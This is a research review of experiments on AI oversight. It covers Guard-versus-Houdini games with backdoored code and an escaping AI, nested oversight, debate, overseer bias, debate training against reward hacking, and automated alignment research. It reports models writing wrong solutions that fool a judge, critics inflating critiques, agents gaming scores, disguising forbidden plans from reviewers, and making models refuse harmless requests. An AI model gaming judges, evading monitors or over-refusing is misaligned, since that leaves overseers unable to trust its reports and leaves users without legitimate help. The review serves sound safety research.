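Each reply to the regress argument makes an assumption that experiments can test, such as that a weak judge can follow a debate between two stronger systems. We can learn more about monitoring from experiments that closely resemble a monitor's job. During training, a monitor looks for gaming without an answer key, and the model it watches learns from its verdicts. Few experiments meet all these conditions. Most do not train the overseen model against the overseer, and the overseer looks for wrong answers or planted sabotage rather than gaming.

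### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels and colleagues did more than calculate how quickly a chain of overseers weakens. They also measured how well one language model can oversee another, using four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, one Houdini hides among five Guards, who discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate a player.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard picks one.
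- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini adds a hidden fault to a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

From the results, each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. Elo is the rating system that chess players use. If G and H are the two players' ratings, then

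chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis did about the same as weaker ones. In Mafia, both roles improved with ability, but Guards improved faster. The Backdoor Code results were worrying because Houdinis improved steeply with ability and Guards hardly at all. However, the stronger Houdinis' backdoors were no harder to spot, and these models did better only because they wrote working backdoors more often.

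### How many levels a chain should have

In nested oversight, a weak Guard avoids facing a much stronger Houdini directly by overseeing a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next one. More levels make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so there is a best number of levels.

Suppose a Guard wins 99% of the time against a Houdini of equal general ability and 50% of the time against one 800 points stronger. The formula then gives these results for overseeing the stronger model.

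| Levels | Gap at each level | Chance that each level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 160 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 10 | 80 | 98.4% | 85% |
| 20 | 40 | 98.8% | 78% |

Five levels is the best choice here. Engels and colleagues show that when a game strongly favours the Guards, the best number of levels approaches one for every 174 points of the total gap.

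Nesting can extend a Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini to stronger Houdinis, but it doesn't help if the Guard has no such advantage. If a Guard wins only half its games against an equally capable Houdini, a single Guard facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two levels of 200 points each succeed 6% of the time. In that case, each level succeeds at most 50% of the time, so two levels succeed at most 25% of the time and three at most 12.5%.

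Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four games, choosing the best number of levels for each. At a general gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times in 11, oversight succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%.

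These percentages are rough extrapolations. The weakest and strongest models in the study were 274 points apart, so a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond any model tested. Engels and colleagues measured single levels of oversight and did not run a chain. They also assume that the overseen model can be trusted as the next Guard if the current Guard wins, but finding a backdoor in a program does not make the model that wrote it trustworthy.

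The games also leave out training. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to, and they had no chance to learn what the Guards missed. Backdoor Code is the game closest to specification gaming, since the program passes its tests but still behaves wrongly, though people would find many of its backdoors obvious. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the slopes may differ for current models.

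### What debate does for a judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier debate experiments gave mixed results. In a 2024 study by Khan and others, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, used weak language models as judges. When the debaters had no private text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

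Monitoring could resemble either study. Debate can give the judge new information when two debaters have read a million-character transcript and the judge sees only the passages they quote. It has less to add when the judge must decide whether a 30-line program is a hack, because the judge can already read all of it.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without private information. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. A judge chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

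Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase. It did not rise when a single model argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made people doubt their first answer and guess would have raised it to 50%. The study's five human experiments had 507 participants in total, or about 100 each. With 100 judges, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

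Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related claims that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of a real effect.

Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Panels with weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel method significantly improved the language models' accuracy. In panels of identical models, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, which is another reason to combine different monitors.

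The debaters in this study followed prompts and did not learn from the judges' verdicts. They debated factual questions, so the results apply more to monitors that check claims than to monitors that look for tampering.

### When the overseer knows that the model is usually right

Another difficulty for human overseers is knowing that the system they are checking is usually correct. Recchia and colleagues measured the effect of this in the first of their two studies of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's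 four questions.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Splitting the questions by whether the model was right shows why.

| Model's own answer | Questions | People's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 37.5% |

People answered correctly on 72 questions that the model had initially got wrong, but incorrectly on about 104 that it had got right. Careful checking contributed little to some of the 72 correct answers. In 20 cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

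Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a debate with one turn each. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made people less willing to follow the model. They were also more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Their reanalysis of a more optimistic 2022 experiment by Bowman and others suggests why results differ. In that experiment, people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, however, those who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have gained mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

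GPT-3.5 is an old model and the questions were not about gaming, but the bias could affect the random audits that developers use to estimate how much gaming a monitor misses. An auditor who receives only unflagged runs knows that the monitor passed them all and is usually right. Mixing in flagged runs and hiding the verdicts would remove that cue.

### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

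Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a monitor's job. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging whether each solution was correct, and it did not change during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run.

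With the judge alone, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth.

In the debate version, a critic argues against each solution before the judge decides. If six of the judge's eight votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer with a critic than without one, and the solver kept most of the accuracy it had gained.

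At its peak, the solver trained with debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The two-point gain over the judge alone is small. The slower decline after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Part of the difference may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, which could delay gaming even if the critic had no effect.

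A critic can also game the judge. In early runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with word limits of up to 150 words. They think debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to gaming of the judge. However, a critic may need more space to explain a subtle fault. For monitoring, 150 words would be plenty to point out a deleted test but might be too few to explain why a large program's design cannot work.

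Kenton and colleagues also tested a further level of criticism, in which the solver replies to the critique before the judge decides. With an even weaker judge, gaming began sooner, but adding the reply offset this. This result is evidence that an extra level can compensate for a weaker overseer, at least once and in a subject where mistakes are easy to point out.

Other experiments with critics are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and others, also on mathematics, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, so the critic had little to learn about finding real faults. Gould and others found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic added little. Elasky and others found that without training, a critic helps only if it is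 better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before adding a critic to a monitor, a developer should therefore test whether the critic can find the gaming on its own.

### Calibrated caution

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight given to an agent's overseers after each outcome. They tested it on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes, one each with low, medium and high effort. About half of the time, it was instructed to hide a security vulnerability in the high-effort fix. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw each fix alongside four random files from the project and scored it.

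The next table shows the share of vulnerable fixes that the method accepted and the share of bugs it solved. The last column gives a baseline without overseers, in which the developer uses the high-effort fix on a random share of bugs and the low-effort fix on the rest. The developer picks the share that lets through as many vulnerabilities as the method does.

| Target for vulnerable fixes | Vulnerable fixes accepted | Bugs solved | Bugs solved by random choice |
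|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

Always using the low-effort fix solved 12.0% of bugs with no vulnerabilities, and always using the high-effort fix solved 29.0% with vulnerabilities in 55.0%.

The method stayed close to its targets, as the theory predicts, because it received feedback after every choice on whether the fix was vulnerable. Overman and Bayati knew which fixes were vulnerable because they had asked for the vulnerabilities. In ordinary use, a developer would know about a vulnerability only if somebody discovered it later. The overseers also solved at most about four more bugs out of 300 than random choice would have, so this test gives little evidence that they could recognise a vulnerable fix.

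Overman and Bayati's method did have one advantage over a simpler scheme in which the overseers voted and the developer kept adjusting the threshold for accepting a fix. When the chance of a planted vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the voting scheme let through far more vulnerabilities than its target allowed, while their method stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

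They also ran the method on text adventure games that tempt the player to lie, steal or do harm. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9%, down from 21.5% without oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and separate calls to the same model identified the violations. The guarantee therefore covers only violations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises.

The guarantee also takes time to become useful. It allows the harm rate to exceed the target by up to

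((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / number of actions

where λ_safe is the caution level at which the agent always takes the safe default, λ_start is its initial level and η is the step size. With values of 0.8, 0 and 0.1, the excess could be 9 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.09 points after 10,000. Overman and Bayati say that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average.

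### AI systems that do oversight research

If language models could improve oversight methods, overseers might keep up with the models they watch. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

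Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks, but it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

Some agents gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it instructed the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Another ran pieces of code against tests to find out which pieces worked. Both approaches raised the measured accuracy without showing how to learn from a weak teacher, which was the purpose of the task. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

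A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind. For each benchmark, the study calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

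share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would score 8%, compared with 32.5% under an ordinary average. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate evaluator rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

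The leading methods improved on the untrained model for all ten problems, even on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because each person submitted an idea they could not test or revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

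Monitors read all 1,601 of the agents' attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Agents also disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some attempts involved more than one of these tactics. Only the lucky resubmissions worked, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

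The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that these monitors detected. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each attempt piece by piece, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspicious cases. Opus 4.8 also powered the agents and approved their code before training, so the agents, the code reviewer and the final judge could share blind spots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on reward could manipulate the evaluations.

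Proxy divergence was much more common than cheating in one of the study's larger runs, which tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. An automated audit scored the model's conversations. The highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests, and the evaluator rejected it. The best attempt that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 made the model refuse too much. The evaluator caught this because the researchers had expected it and added a separate measure of refusals. A search for rule-breaking would have missed it, because training a model to refuse more breaks no rule.

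Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried a small step like those nested oversight requires. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so the score is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test would be.

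The problems in the study were ones that existing benchmarks could measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research without such measures could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A developer would then believe the next model was safe when it was not.
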